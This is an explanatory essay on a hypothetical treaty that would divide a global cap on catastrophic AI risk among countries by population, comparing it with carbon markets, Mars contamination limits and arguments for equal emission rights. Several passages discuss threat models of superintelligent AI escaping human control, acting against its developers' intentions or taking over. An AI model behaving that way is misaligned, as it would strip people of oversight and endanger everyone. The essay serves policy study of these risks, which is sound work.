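# Sharing a global limit on catastrophic AI risk equally by population

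## What a population-based limit on AI risk would be

A population-based limit on AI risk is a hypothetical international rule for dangerous AI development. Governments would agree on a maximum total chance of global catastrophe from AI in a given period, and each state would receive a share of that total in proportion to its population. States could then trade their shares, much as companies and governments already trade rights to emit carbon dioxide.

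If governments agreed to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from AI in the coming year, a figure used here only as an illustration, the world would have 1,000 units of risk to divide, each a one-in-a-million chance. A state with 200 million people, about 2.5 per cent of the world's population, would receive 25 units. If it had no frontier developer (an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest existing capability), it would have no company that could use them. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the population, would receive roughly 40 units, but its developers may need several hundred.

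Most states would be in the same position as the state with 200 million people. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Nearly all the demand for risk units would therefore come from one or two buyer states, which need more than their share. Seller states, which need less than their share, would hold most of the units. A seller state could sell or lease its units, invite a foreign developer to work on its territory, keep the units for a later year, or cancel them so that nobody can use them.

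### What the units would measure

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability that AI development or use causes harm on a global scale, up to loss of human control or extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this could happen. For example, criminals or terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons, or new military capabilities might tempt a state to strike first. They think humanity could probably survive such disasters. They worry more about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which might permanently take control away from people and plausibly cause their extinction.

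Scher and his co-authors, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, also collect estimates of the danger. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These are personal judgements about the whole future of AI.

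A yearly limit on risk has to be expressed as a rate. The usual measure is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Independent hazards add up. If one developer creates a hazard of 300 units a year and another creates 200, the total is 500, so risk can at least be thought of as a quantity that states might divide. At high levels, the hazard differs noticeably from the probability of catastrophe. A hazard of 500,000 units a year means a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe within the year, rather than 50 per cent, because the catastrophe can happen only once. It is much less clear whether anyone can measure a developer's hazard well enough to issue permits for it.

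### Caps, permits and trading

The other parts of the scheme come from environmental policy. A cap is a limit on the total amount of something harmful that a group may produce in a given period. For AI, the cap would be a risk allowance, the total catastrophic AI risk that an agreement permits worldwide in that period. A permit is the right to use one unit of that total. Trading lets permit holders buy and sell permits among themselves while the total stays fixed.

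The European Union launched a carbon market of this kind in 2005. Suppose one power company can avoid a tonne of emissions for €20 and another only for €80. At a permit price of €50, the first company cuts an extra tonne and sells the permit to the second. Each is €30 better off, and total emissions do not change. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), writes that regulators issued too many permits at first and that prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent, though that figure includes reductions from causes other than trading.

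The two simplest ways to allocate the initial permits are by past use and by population. Allocation by past use, which climate economists call grandfathering, gives each holder permits in proportion to what it emitted before the scheme began. For AI, this would give nearly all the permits to the United States and China. The state with 200 million people would receive none, because it has created no frontier risk, whereas allocation by population would give it 25 units.

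Permits could be allocated by population or by grandfathering, which gives them free to the states that already create the risk. In theory, the same developers could end up doing the same work under either rule, because those who start without permits can buy them. But under a population rule, those states would have to pay the others for permits. The theory assumes that every holder will sell at some price, and a government that objects to frontier AI altogether may refuse.

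### Limits that researchers have proposed

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, comes closest to a cap on risk itself. The project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, sets out four options for regulating American companies. Three are measures that an auditor can check fairly directly: a temporary halt to improving frontier models, minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research, and a ban on using the newest models to do AI research. The fourth is a limit on existential risk, which includes extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. For example, each company might have to keep the risk it creates below 1 per cent a month.

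Under this fourth option, the government would require several outside assessors with the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk that the company will create over a specified future period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn by trial and error from an irreversible failure. One advantage of this method is that a company could meet its limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, which would not help it meet a limit on computing power.

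The 1 per cent figure comes from a worked example. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that, with the limit in force, the United States could cut that chance to about 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1 per cent risk in each gives a total risk of about 42 per cent.

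This limit is very loose. One per cent is about 10,000 risk units, so a single company could use ten times as many in one month as the whole world received for a year in the illustration above. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Much of the difference is due to rivalry between the United States and China, because the threshold reflects what the United States might achieve alone while China does not regulate adequately.

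The limit also applies to each company separately, so a fourth company would add another 1 per cent a month to the total permitted risk unless the regulator lowered the limit for every company. If an international version kept this rule, a state's permitted risk would depend on how many frontier companies it had. The state with 200 million people has no such companies, so it would be allowed no risk.

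Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, would limit computing power, or compute, instead of risk itself. Cloud providers already meter and bill for compute, so a regulator can measure it much more easily than risk. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for those runs. Independent evaluators would supply a multiplier for each developer based on its safeguards. For illustration, a run that needs 100 permits at the standard rate might need 70 with strong safeguards and 150 with weak ones. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rule.

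Developers hold the permits in this design. The auction revenue could pay for auditors, testing facilities and other safety-related public goods in emerging economies that lack them. Christoph admits that compute is not the same as harm and that developers may split up their work to stay below the threshold. Another trading proposal, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), responds instead to AI's energy use and the cost of computing for academics and small companies.

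Scher and colleagues would leave no allowance of risk to divide. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and would halt the advance towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement of November 2025 prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations). Some models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and verify their use. The thresholds are the same in every country and do not limit the number of smaller runs, so they do not depend on population.

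The most detailed of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Ryuta Hamamoto, in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), goes through the plan year by year. In 2029 the United States proposes a verified slowdown and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their holdings, each side inspects the other's facilities, and companies stop training new models but continue to run existing ones. Most other countries join by the end of that year. Research resumes in 2030 on four principles:

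- Governments slow development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies make almost all AI research public.
- Many companies and countries gain access to advanced AI.
- Progress remains reversible, above all because governments can switch off data centres.

In one scenario, governments pause any further increase in AI capability in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and allow a careful move towards superintelligence only in 2040. Five of its authors put the chance that anything like this happens at between 3 and 15 per cent.

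Plan A includes a cap-and-trade scheme for robots and compute. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main figures. Member countries let robot and compute production grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a type of AI chip, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The scheme's purpose is partly military. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of a power whose economy grows by 150 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the first economy to the second would have risen about ninefold, and the first power could crush its rival.

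### How Plan A divides its total among states

Plan A is the only one of these proposals that divides a worldwide total among countries, and it does not divide it by population. According to Hamamoto, the United States receives 35 per cent of compute and robots, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. Equal shares per person would give them about 4, 17 and 79 per cent. The American share is more than eight times what a population rule would give, while China's is only slightly above its population share. The remaining 45 per cent goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, so the state with 200 million people might get very little of it.

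Other parts of the plan also depend on how powerful countries are or what they possess. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, expects the agreement eventually to include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from an interview. Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining states as observers without a real vote, which follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. When countries in the scenario disagree about which training methods are too dangerous, a majority decides, with each nation's vote weighted by its "bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, objects that this is not a decision procedure and that governments would hesitate to sign without one. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose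 arrangement would improve on the present situation.

Payments to individuals are just as unequal. American adults each receive $45,000 from permit fees in 2032, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. Hamamoto notes that the authors call this a concession to political reality and do not consider it fair.

*Plan A by AI 2040* mentions a per-capita limit only in a remark on how the United States and China might divide robot permits. Such a limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has. According to the commentary, there is no natural point on which the two could agree. For frontier AI, their interests would presumably be reversed, since the United States has the lead and China has four times as many people.

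As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal to divide a global limit on AI risk among countries by population. The scheme is adapted from climate policy, where negotiators and campaigners have argued for more than three decades over equal emission rights for every person. The best-known version, contraction and convergence, would shrink total global emissions while moving countries from their current shares to equal shares per person by a set date.

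Anyone applying the same rule to AI has to establish whether risk can be divided the way tonnes of carbon can, and why each person should have an equal claim to it. It is also unclear whether a state should be allowed to sell units that expose its own citizens and everyone else to the risk of catastrophe, and who should receive the money. The large AI powers would also have to accept a cap that requires them to pay most of the world for permission to continue.

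## Whether AI risk can be divided like carbon

Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to divide among countries. Global warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions since industrialisation, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total of emissions. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, call this maximum the carbon quota. They estimate it at 3,500 billion tonnes, counted from 1870, for an even chance of keeping warming to 2 °C. People had emitted 1,922 billion tonnes by the end of 2012, which left about 1,400 billion for fossil fuels and industry after an allowance for future land clearing.

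A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on warming whether it comes from Ohio or Lagos, and governments can calculate most emissions from the coal, oil and gas a country burns. Other influences on the climate are harder to divide. Emissions from land clearing, about 8 per cent of the total in 2013, are uncertain, especially for single regions. Some gases and airborne particles act only briefly or locally, and some particles cool the climate. Raupach and colleagues therefore divide only the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry.

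Fossil carbon comes close to meeting four conditions for a quantity that states can share and trade:

- It is measurable, so inspectors can check how much each country produces.
- It is additive: the national amounts sum to the global total.
- It is attributable, because each tonne has one identifiable source.
- It is interchangeable, because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it.

AI risk looks most like carbon on the second condition, because independent hazards add up.

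### How hazards add up

If a developer creates a hazard of h over some period, the chance that it causes no catastrophe in that period is exp(−h), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −h. For several independent developers, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying these terms adds the exponents, so only the sum of the hazards, H, matters. The probability of catastrophe is

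P = 1 − exp(−H)

The AI Futures Project's example limit is a hazard of 1 per cent a month. If three developers each create that hazard for a year, H = 3 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.36, or 360,000 risk units, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.36), about 30 per cent.

Percentage points of probability would be a poor unit for permits. One of these developers alone creates an 11.3 per cent chance of catastrophe in the year, two create 21.3 per cent and three create 30.2 per cent, so the third seems to add less than the first, although all three do the same thing. Each developer adds 0.12 if the regulator measures hazard instead, regardless of the order in which they are counted.

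### Risk from running models and risk from improving them

A real developer's hazard would not stay constant. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates two sources of hazard. The first is having a model of a given capability in use. This hazard builds up month by month, because the longer a model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Gan calls it "state hazard", after the state of the technology, but "operating hazard" is clearer here because "state" could be read as "country". The second source, step hazard, comes from training a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

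In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × pace) × exp(−S)

where h is the operating hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion.

A yearly allowance affects the two kinds differently. Suppose running a country's models uses 200 units a year and developing the next generation takes 3,000 units in total. Finishing in one year would use 3,200 units. Spreading the work over three years would use 1,200 units a year, which fits a much smaller allowance, but the total would rise to 3,600 because the models would run for three years instead of one.

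Safety research can reverse that result. In Gan's scenario, a developer usually spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research, and a year at that rate cuts all later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If that reduction came at the end of each year, the three-year plan would use 1,200 units, then about 430, then about 150, fewer than 1,800 in all. The case for slowing down therefore depends on what developers learn in the extra time, because delay without any learning only adds operating hazard.

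A yearly allowance therefore limits how fast developers advance but not how far they eventually go. To limit the total, governments would need a cumulative allowance like the carbon quota.

Timing matters much more for AI risk than for carbon. Gan keeps the AI Futures Project's figures for development at full speed, 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and assumes that danger rises steeply with capability. Under these assumptions, the hazard grows from 4,700 units a month at the start to 1.2 million a month at the end, with three-quarters of the total in the last three months. A ceiling of 49,200 units a month for the whole industry would have no effect until month 13.

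Near the end, slowing down might not be enough. If developers had gained no safety knowledge, just running the most capable model would create 2.8 million units a month, 57 times that ceiling. A developer that stopped all capability research would still exceed its limit, so it would have to switch the model off or do the safety research before building it. Gan calculates that the necessary learning would take at least 17 months, even if all compute went to safety research. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of the actual danger.

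### The probability limit for Mars

Scientists have tried before to divide a small probability among states. In the 1960s they worried that microbes on spacecraft might spread on Mars before anyone could look for native life. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed that the chance of contaminating the planet during its biological exploration should be at most one in a thousand, which equals the 1,000 risk units in the earlier illustration. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), each spacefaring nation received a fraction of this shared limit. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002) explains that each state then divided its fraction among its planned missions.

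Engineers checked whether a mission fitted its share by multiplying the number of microbes on the spacecraft by a series of factors: the fraction that would remain after sterilisation, and the chances of surviving the flight, reaching the surface, escaping from the spacecraft and growing on Mars. They could test or model most of these, but they had very little evidence about growth on Mars, and estimates of that chance varied by a factor of as much as ten billion between 1964 and 1978. A US committee reluctantly supplied a value in 1978 because the rules required one.

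In 1984, COSPAR stopped using the probability limit as its central rule and introduced categories of mission based on destination and type. Each category had its own precautions, such as clean-room assembly or sterilisation, which inspectors could check directly.

The states involved had also followed different practices. *Planetary Contamination II*, an article comparing Soviet and American policy, argued that COSPAR should first estimate how many microbes had already reached Mars and Venus and how many more would arrive on Soviet missions. Otherwise, a country might spend far more on its own missions without noticeably reducing the chance of contamination.

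One poorly understood factor made the Mars shares almost impossible to check. An estimate of whether a frontier model will escape human control contains several such factors, so an AI risk allowance would probably be hard to check too.

### Why developers' risks do not simply add

The Mars calculation had another weakness, which applies directly to AI. It assumed that each microbe's survival was independent of the others'. Harrison and North (1973) objected in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* that every microbe's survival depends on the same unknown, the Martian environment. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that every microbe from Earth can survive on Mars, and that otherwise none can. Releasing 1,000 microbes is then no more dangerous than releasing one. If each microbe instead had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of surviving, releasing 1,000 would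 create almost a one-in-ten chance of contamination.

Frontier developers may likewise depend on the same unknown, because they use similar training methods and safety techniques. In the earlier example, each of three developers had an 11.3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If that figure reflects doubt about whether one technique they all use works, either all three fail or none does. The total risk is then 11.3 per cent instead of 30, and stopping one developer would not reduce it. The regulator would have charged the three for 360,000 units when the true total was 120,000.

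An error in that direction is at least cautious. But if the shared technique works less well than assessors believe, every developer exceeds its share at the same time, whereas errors in measuring the emissions of thousands of factories partly cancel out.

Risks also fail to add when the first success decides the outcome. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers that each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to build one determines whether humanity survives, and has only a 10 per cent chance of having made its AI safe enough. One such developer creates a 72 per cent chance of catastrophe, two create 86.4 per cent and three 89.3 per cent. Converting these figures to hazards does not make them additive. The first developer adds a hazard of 1.27, the second 0.72 and the third 0.24, although the three are identical.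 A regulator could assign each a third of the total, but this accounting convention would not measure what any one of them had caused.

Competition can make developers more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how much compute to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. In the main version, an additional company adds no hazard if every company's speed stays the same. But the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four, because each newcomer makes the others race harder. Assessors would find much of the extra hazard at the older companies and count it against them.

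Permits would correct part of this. Each company in the model counts only a third of the hazard that its research creates for the three companies. A well-set permit price might make it count all of that hazard, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent. A common limit on research would lower it to 6 per cent. The gap between 33 and 6 per cent is due to the race for the prize, which has no close equivalent in the usual case for pricing carbon. A binding cap could still stop the race if someone could measure hazard well enough to enforce it.

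Copying makes it harder to attribute risk to a particular country. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the follower then loses control of a model, the accident happens in its data centres, but the leader supplied much of the capability. Theft is an extreme case, because a state that steals a finished model acquires the capability at once, possibly without the safeguards. A permit system would have to decide whether to count the resulting risk against the thief, the state that failed to protect the model, or both.

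Gan also finds that a risk ceiling in the leading country can raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. Cutting one country's carbon emissions can also raise emissions elsewhere, but with AI the result could be two dangerous programmes instead of one. A worldwide cap that also bound the follower would prevent this, so the finding is mainly a reason not to leave a major developer out of the agreement.

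The benefits of safety research spread too. If one developer publishes a method that halves the hazard of similar models, its competitors need half as many units, but the developer that paid for the research gets no credit for the units it saved them. A scheme could award extra units for published research, but assessors would then have to estimate how much the research reduced risk across the whole industry, which is harder than estimating one company's hazard.

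### Counting estimates or counting compute

Governments could issue permits for the hazard that assessors estimate, or for compute as a proxy for it. The table compares both with fossil carbon.

| Condition | Fossil carbon | Estimated hazard | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Largely, from fuel use | Only by expert judgement | Yes, where inspectors have access |
| Additive | Yes | Only if developers are independent | Yes, but the risk it creates may not be |
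| Attributable | To the emitter | Unclear after copying, racing or shared research | To whoever runs the chips |
| Interchangeable | Yes | Only if assessors make similar errors | No, because equal amounts can create very different risks |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk estimates address the danger directly but are highly unreliable, while compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk. They recommend that companies use a limit on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then test models for those capabilities. They would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, partly because a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

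Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust the estimates more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the modelling of frontier AI risk as at an early stage compared with nuclear power or aviation. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and it is hard to model how risks affect one another. A permit market needs a single score for risk, and the paper warns that such a score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

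Company policies do not define a measurable unit of risk that could be divided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* found that companies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that their plans for loss of control often consist of open research directions.

Published probabilities differ widely as well. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent with a forecasting group's 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100 and with median answers of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to about 1.4 million risk units, and one of 5 per cent to about 51,000. The estimates cover different periods and events, so they conflict less than they appear to. But a regulator issuing units would have to choose one method, and that choice might change the number of permits a developer needed by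 a factor of 27.

Many companies avoid the problem by assessing marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) agree in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this is usually easier than estimating total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models as a possible baseline. With that baseline, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed, and people may combine two models to do more harm than either would allow alone.

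The marginal risk attributed to a new model depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

Marginal risk would be a dangerous unit for a worldwide allowance. In the LessWrong example, each of the three developers adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk that the other two create. These contributions sum to less than 9 points, but the total risk is 89 per cent. A regulator that counted only each developer's marginal risk against the allowance could believe the world was well below its ceiling.

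Trade would magnify errors in risk estimates. If assessors underestimate a buyer's risk tenfold, the 100 units it buys permit 1,000 units of actual risk. Developers would also have a reason to work wherever assessors were most lenient. The AI Futures Project's panel of assessors would reduce this problem within one country, but an international scheme would need the same panel everywhere. The units would also have to refer to the same kind of harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of a recoverable disaster is not interchangeable with the same chance of extinction.

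Compute avoids most of these disputes, which is why Christoph's cap-and-trade proposal uses it. But equal amounts of compute can create very different risks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that moves some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without changing its capability research. In this example, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, although total compute stays the same. An inspector can count the chips but may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and some work serves both purposes.

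The risk from a given amount of compute also changes over time. Gan assumes that by the end of the 18 months the same compute produces research ten times as fast, because better models help to build their successors. To keep hazard constant, a compute limit would have to shrink as models improved. Christoph's multiplier for safeguards could adjust for some of this, but evaluators would have to set it, so the scheme would again depend on their judgements of risk.

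The compromise that Koessler and colleagues suggest for companies could work between states. Assessors would estimate hazard to decide how much compute, or which capabilities, the world should allow, and governments would enforce those limits. An error in converting the estimate into a limit would make the total too high or too low without changing any country's percentage. States could then own a fixed fraction of the limit, though nobody could guarantee how much risk that fraction represents.

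### A limit that people choose

The carbon quota also depends on a political choice about which temperature to stay below and with what probability. Raupach and colleagues give 1,400 billion tonnes of remaining emissions for an even chance of staying below 2 °C, 1,100 billion for a two-in-three chance, and 3,200 billion for an even chance of staying below 3 °C. Once governments have chosen, physics determines roughly how many tonnes they can share. For AI, there is no known way to convert a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe into a number of chips or training runs.

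Past emissions also use up the carbon quota, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. But if people accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of AI catastrophe this year and none follows, no physical limit requires them to accept a smaller risk next year. The models and published methods remain, but assessors would count the hazard from using them again in each later year.

AI risk is probably not a commons, which economists define as a resource that is open to everyone but leaves less for others when someone uses it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give ocean fish stocks as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. People want fish, whereas risk is an unwanted by-product of building capable models, as carbon dioxide is of burning coal. The scarce resource for carbon is the atmosphere's limited room for the gas, but AI has no comparable scarce resource until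 governments agree on a ceiling. Their agreement creates the resource it divides, because a unit that one state uses is then no longer available to another, and governments can exclude anyone who does not hold a permit.

A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues include a stable climate and a low risk of world war among their examples of public goods. Developers have a reason to free-ride, because each pays for its own safety measures while everyone shares the benefit.

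The two descriptions suggest different payments. If safety is a public good, everyone who benefits might reasonably contribute, including the state with 200 million people and no frontier developer. Under a cap with population shares, that state would instead receive money from those who create the risk. Blomquist and colleagues warn that collective responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states. That is a reason to make developers pay for the risk they impose, even if every country helps to fund safety research.

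The carbon comparison therefore holds in part. Developers, like emitters, impose harm on people far outside their own country, a binding limit would make permission to do so scarce, and a scheme can divide any total by population, whatever its unit. But AI risk has no equivalent of the tonne, so although risk units are useful for working out what a scheme would do, inspectors would probably have to enforce limits on compute or capability and revise them as the technology changed. AI risk also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which existed before anyone agreed to share it. Campaigners for equal emission rights could say that the air already belonged to everyone, but equal shares of AI risk need a different justification.

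## The case for equal shares per person

Agarwal and Narain (1991) made an early demand for equal emission rights in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They were responding to the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, which had ranked India as the world's fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases, and they objected to its calculation. People emitted 31.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which oceans, forests and soils absorbed 17.5 billion, leaving 13.6 billion to build up in the air. The institute credited each country with absorption in proportion to its emissions, which gave each American about 14 times as much of the earth's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as each Indian.

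Agarwal and Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, instead divided that capacity by population and then shared out the quotas that low emitters had left unused. This lowered India's calculated contribution to the build-up from 230 million tonnes of carbon to 0.7 million, and raised the American contribution from 1 billion tonnes to 1.5 billion.

They proposed tradable national quotas on the same basis. India would earn $8.3 billion a year from its unused quota. The United States would pay $6.3 billion for extra quotas and $38.3 billion in fines, because it would still emit more than its share of what nature could absorb. The fines would go into a global fund to help countries harmed by climate change and to develop cleaner technology.

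### The argument from a shared atmosphere

The reasoning behind equal emission rights has four steps:

- Nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has earned a special right to it.
- Each person therefore has an equal claim to its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.
- Anyone who emits these gases uses up some of that capacity.
- Each person therefore has an equal right to emit.

Many defenders treat each person's equal claim as obvious. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims to Terrestrial Sink Capacity?*, notes that the philosopher Peter Singer calls it "self-evidently fair", at least as a starting point. The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden builds a fuller defence on Charles Beitz's argument that nobody deserves to be born above an oilfield, so people everywhere should share the benefits of natural resources. Governments usually answer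 that the oil under their territory belongs to them. Vanderheiden avoids that dispute by applying the principle only to resources outside every country's borders, such as the atmosphere.

Defenders of equal shares disagree about whether past emissions should count. In *One World* (2002), Singer proposes ignoring them because governments might then find it easier to agree, as Caney explains in *Just Emissions* (2012). Others would give smaller quotas to countries that have already emitted more than an equal share. Down To Earth's *Equity first* reports that Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, who campaigned for contraction and convergence, would begin with quotas roughly proportional to each country's income.

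### Objections to equal emission rights

The fact that nobody made the atmosphere may not give everyone an equal claim to it. If it has no owner, perhaps anyone may use it without asking. If humanity owns it jointly, the owners might agree on unequal shares. *Natural Resources*, a paper on equality, challenges the idea that people have a birthright to equal benefits from whatever nature provides. Bovens (2011) uses John Locke's theory of property to defend larger shares for countries that already emit a lot. Locke thought that people could acquire unowned land by working it, provided they left enough for others. Defenders of equality can reply that heavy emitters no longer leave enough.

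In the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources*, Megan Blomfield questions whether the atmosphere is the resource being shared, since oceans, soils and plants absorb carbon dioxide, and most soils and forests lie inside national borders. Brazil could claim a larger emissions quota because it contains most of the Amazon rainforest and gives up other uses of the land to preserve it. A defender of equal shares can answer that Brazil is merely lucky to have the forest, but the same is true of Britain's shale gas and Iceland's geothermal energy.

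Mathie considers five grounds for a national claim to a forest's absorptive capacity, including people's attachment to the land and the work they put into it. Mathie concludes that none of them should stop someone who accepts Beitz's principle from supporting equal shares. But anyone who makes this reply needs a view about oil and gas as well as air. *Sharing the Global Emissions Budget* (2019) likewise finds that defenders of equal shares cannot avoid the wider question of who has rights to the world's resources.

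Caney favours equality within and between countries, but doubts that emissions should be divided equally without regard to other goods. Most egalitarians care about people's overall position, so they could accept someone having fewer emission permits but more of something else. Even if people have equal claims only to resources outside national borders, these also include seabed minerals, ocean fish, satellite orbits and radio frequencies. People could have equal shares of the combined value without equal shares of each resource. The philosopher Derek Bell has made similar objections.

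One reply is that negotiators would never finish if they had to settle every question of global justice at once. Caney answers that separating the issues can also cause deadlock. China and India have refused to discuss emissions apart from economic development, and the agreement to protect the ozone layer succeeded partly because it also offered poorer countries money and technology. Caney does accept that some goods need their own rule of equality. Richer citizens should not get fewer votes, because an equal vote expresses equal status.

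Another objection is that people need energy rather than emissions. Caney imagines one person who is allowed to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another who is allowed only 0.75 tonnes but gets the same energy because their home is more efficient. It is hard to see what the second person has lost. Tim Hayward, whom Caney cites, similarly argues that human rights protect subsistence, not the emissions that may help to provide it. People also need different amounts of energy. openDemocracy's *Fun with models* notes that a Siberian probably needs more than a South Sea islander. These objections have less force where people have no affordable alternative to fossil fuels, because a smaller right to emit then means less energy.

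Finally, population is a poor guide to poverty. Some rich countries have many people and some poor ones have few, so a rule based on population can favor rich countries over poor ones. In Agarwal and Narain's figures, Laos had about three times the net emissions per person of the United States, presumably because of forest clearing, while Portugal was within its quota for carbon dioxide. Their scheme would still have moved money mostly from rich countries to poor ones, with twenty developing countries receiving about $30 billion a year.

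### From a shared atmosphere to a shared danger

Very little of this argument applies to AI, where the limit is a political agreement. Blomfield's problem about forests doesn't arise, but there is also no natural resource like the one campaigners wanted to share.

Agarwal and Narain gave no country a quota for CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, because nothing in nature absorbs them. They thought that no country should produce such chemicals, and they counted all existing production as excess. Similarly, no natural process makes a small chance of extinction harmless, so the original argument for equal emission rights would give every person a quota of zero for AI risk.

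Another argument for equal shares is that the danger threatens everyone. An AI that escaped human control and caused extinction would kill people in Lagos as well as in San Francisco. If every life counts equally, each person has an equally strong complaint against anyone who creates that danger without a good enough justification. This argument does not depend on who owns the atmosphere, or on whether anyone owns the risk. It also applies to developers who built the technology by their own work, because building something does not normally give the builder a right to endanger other people with it.

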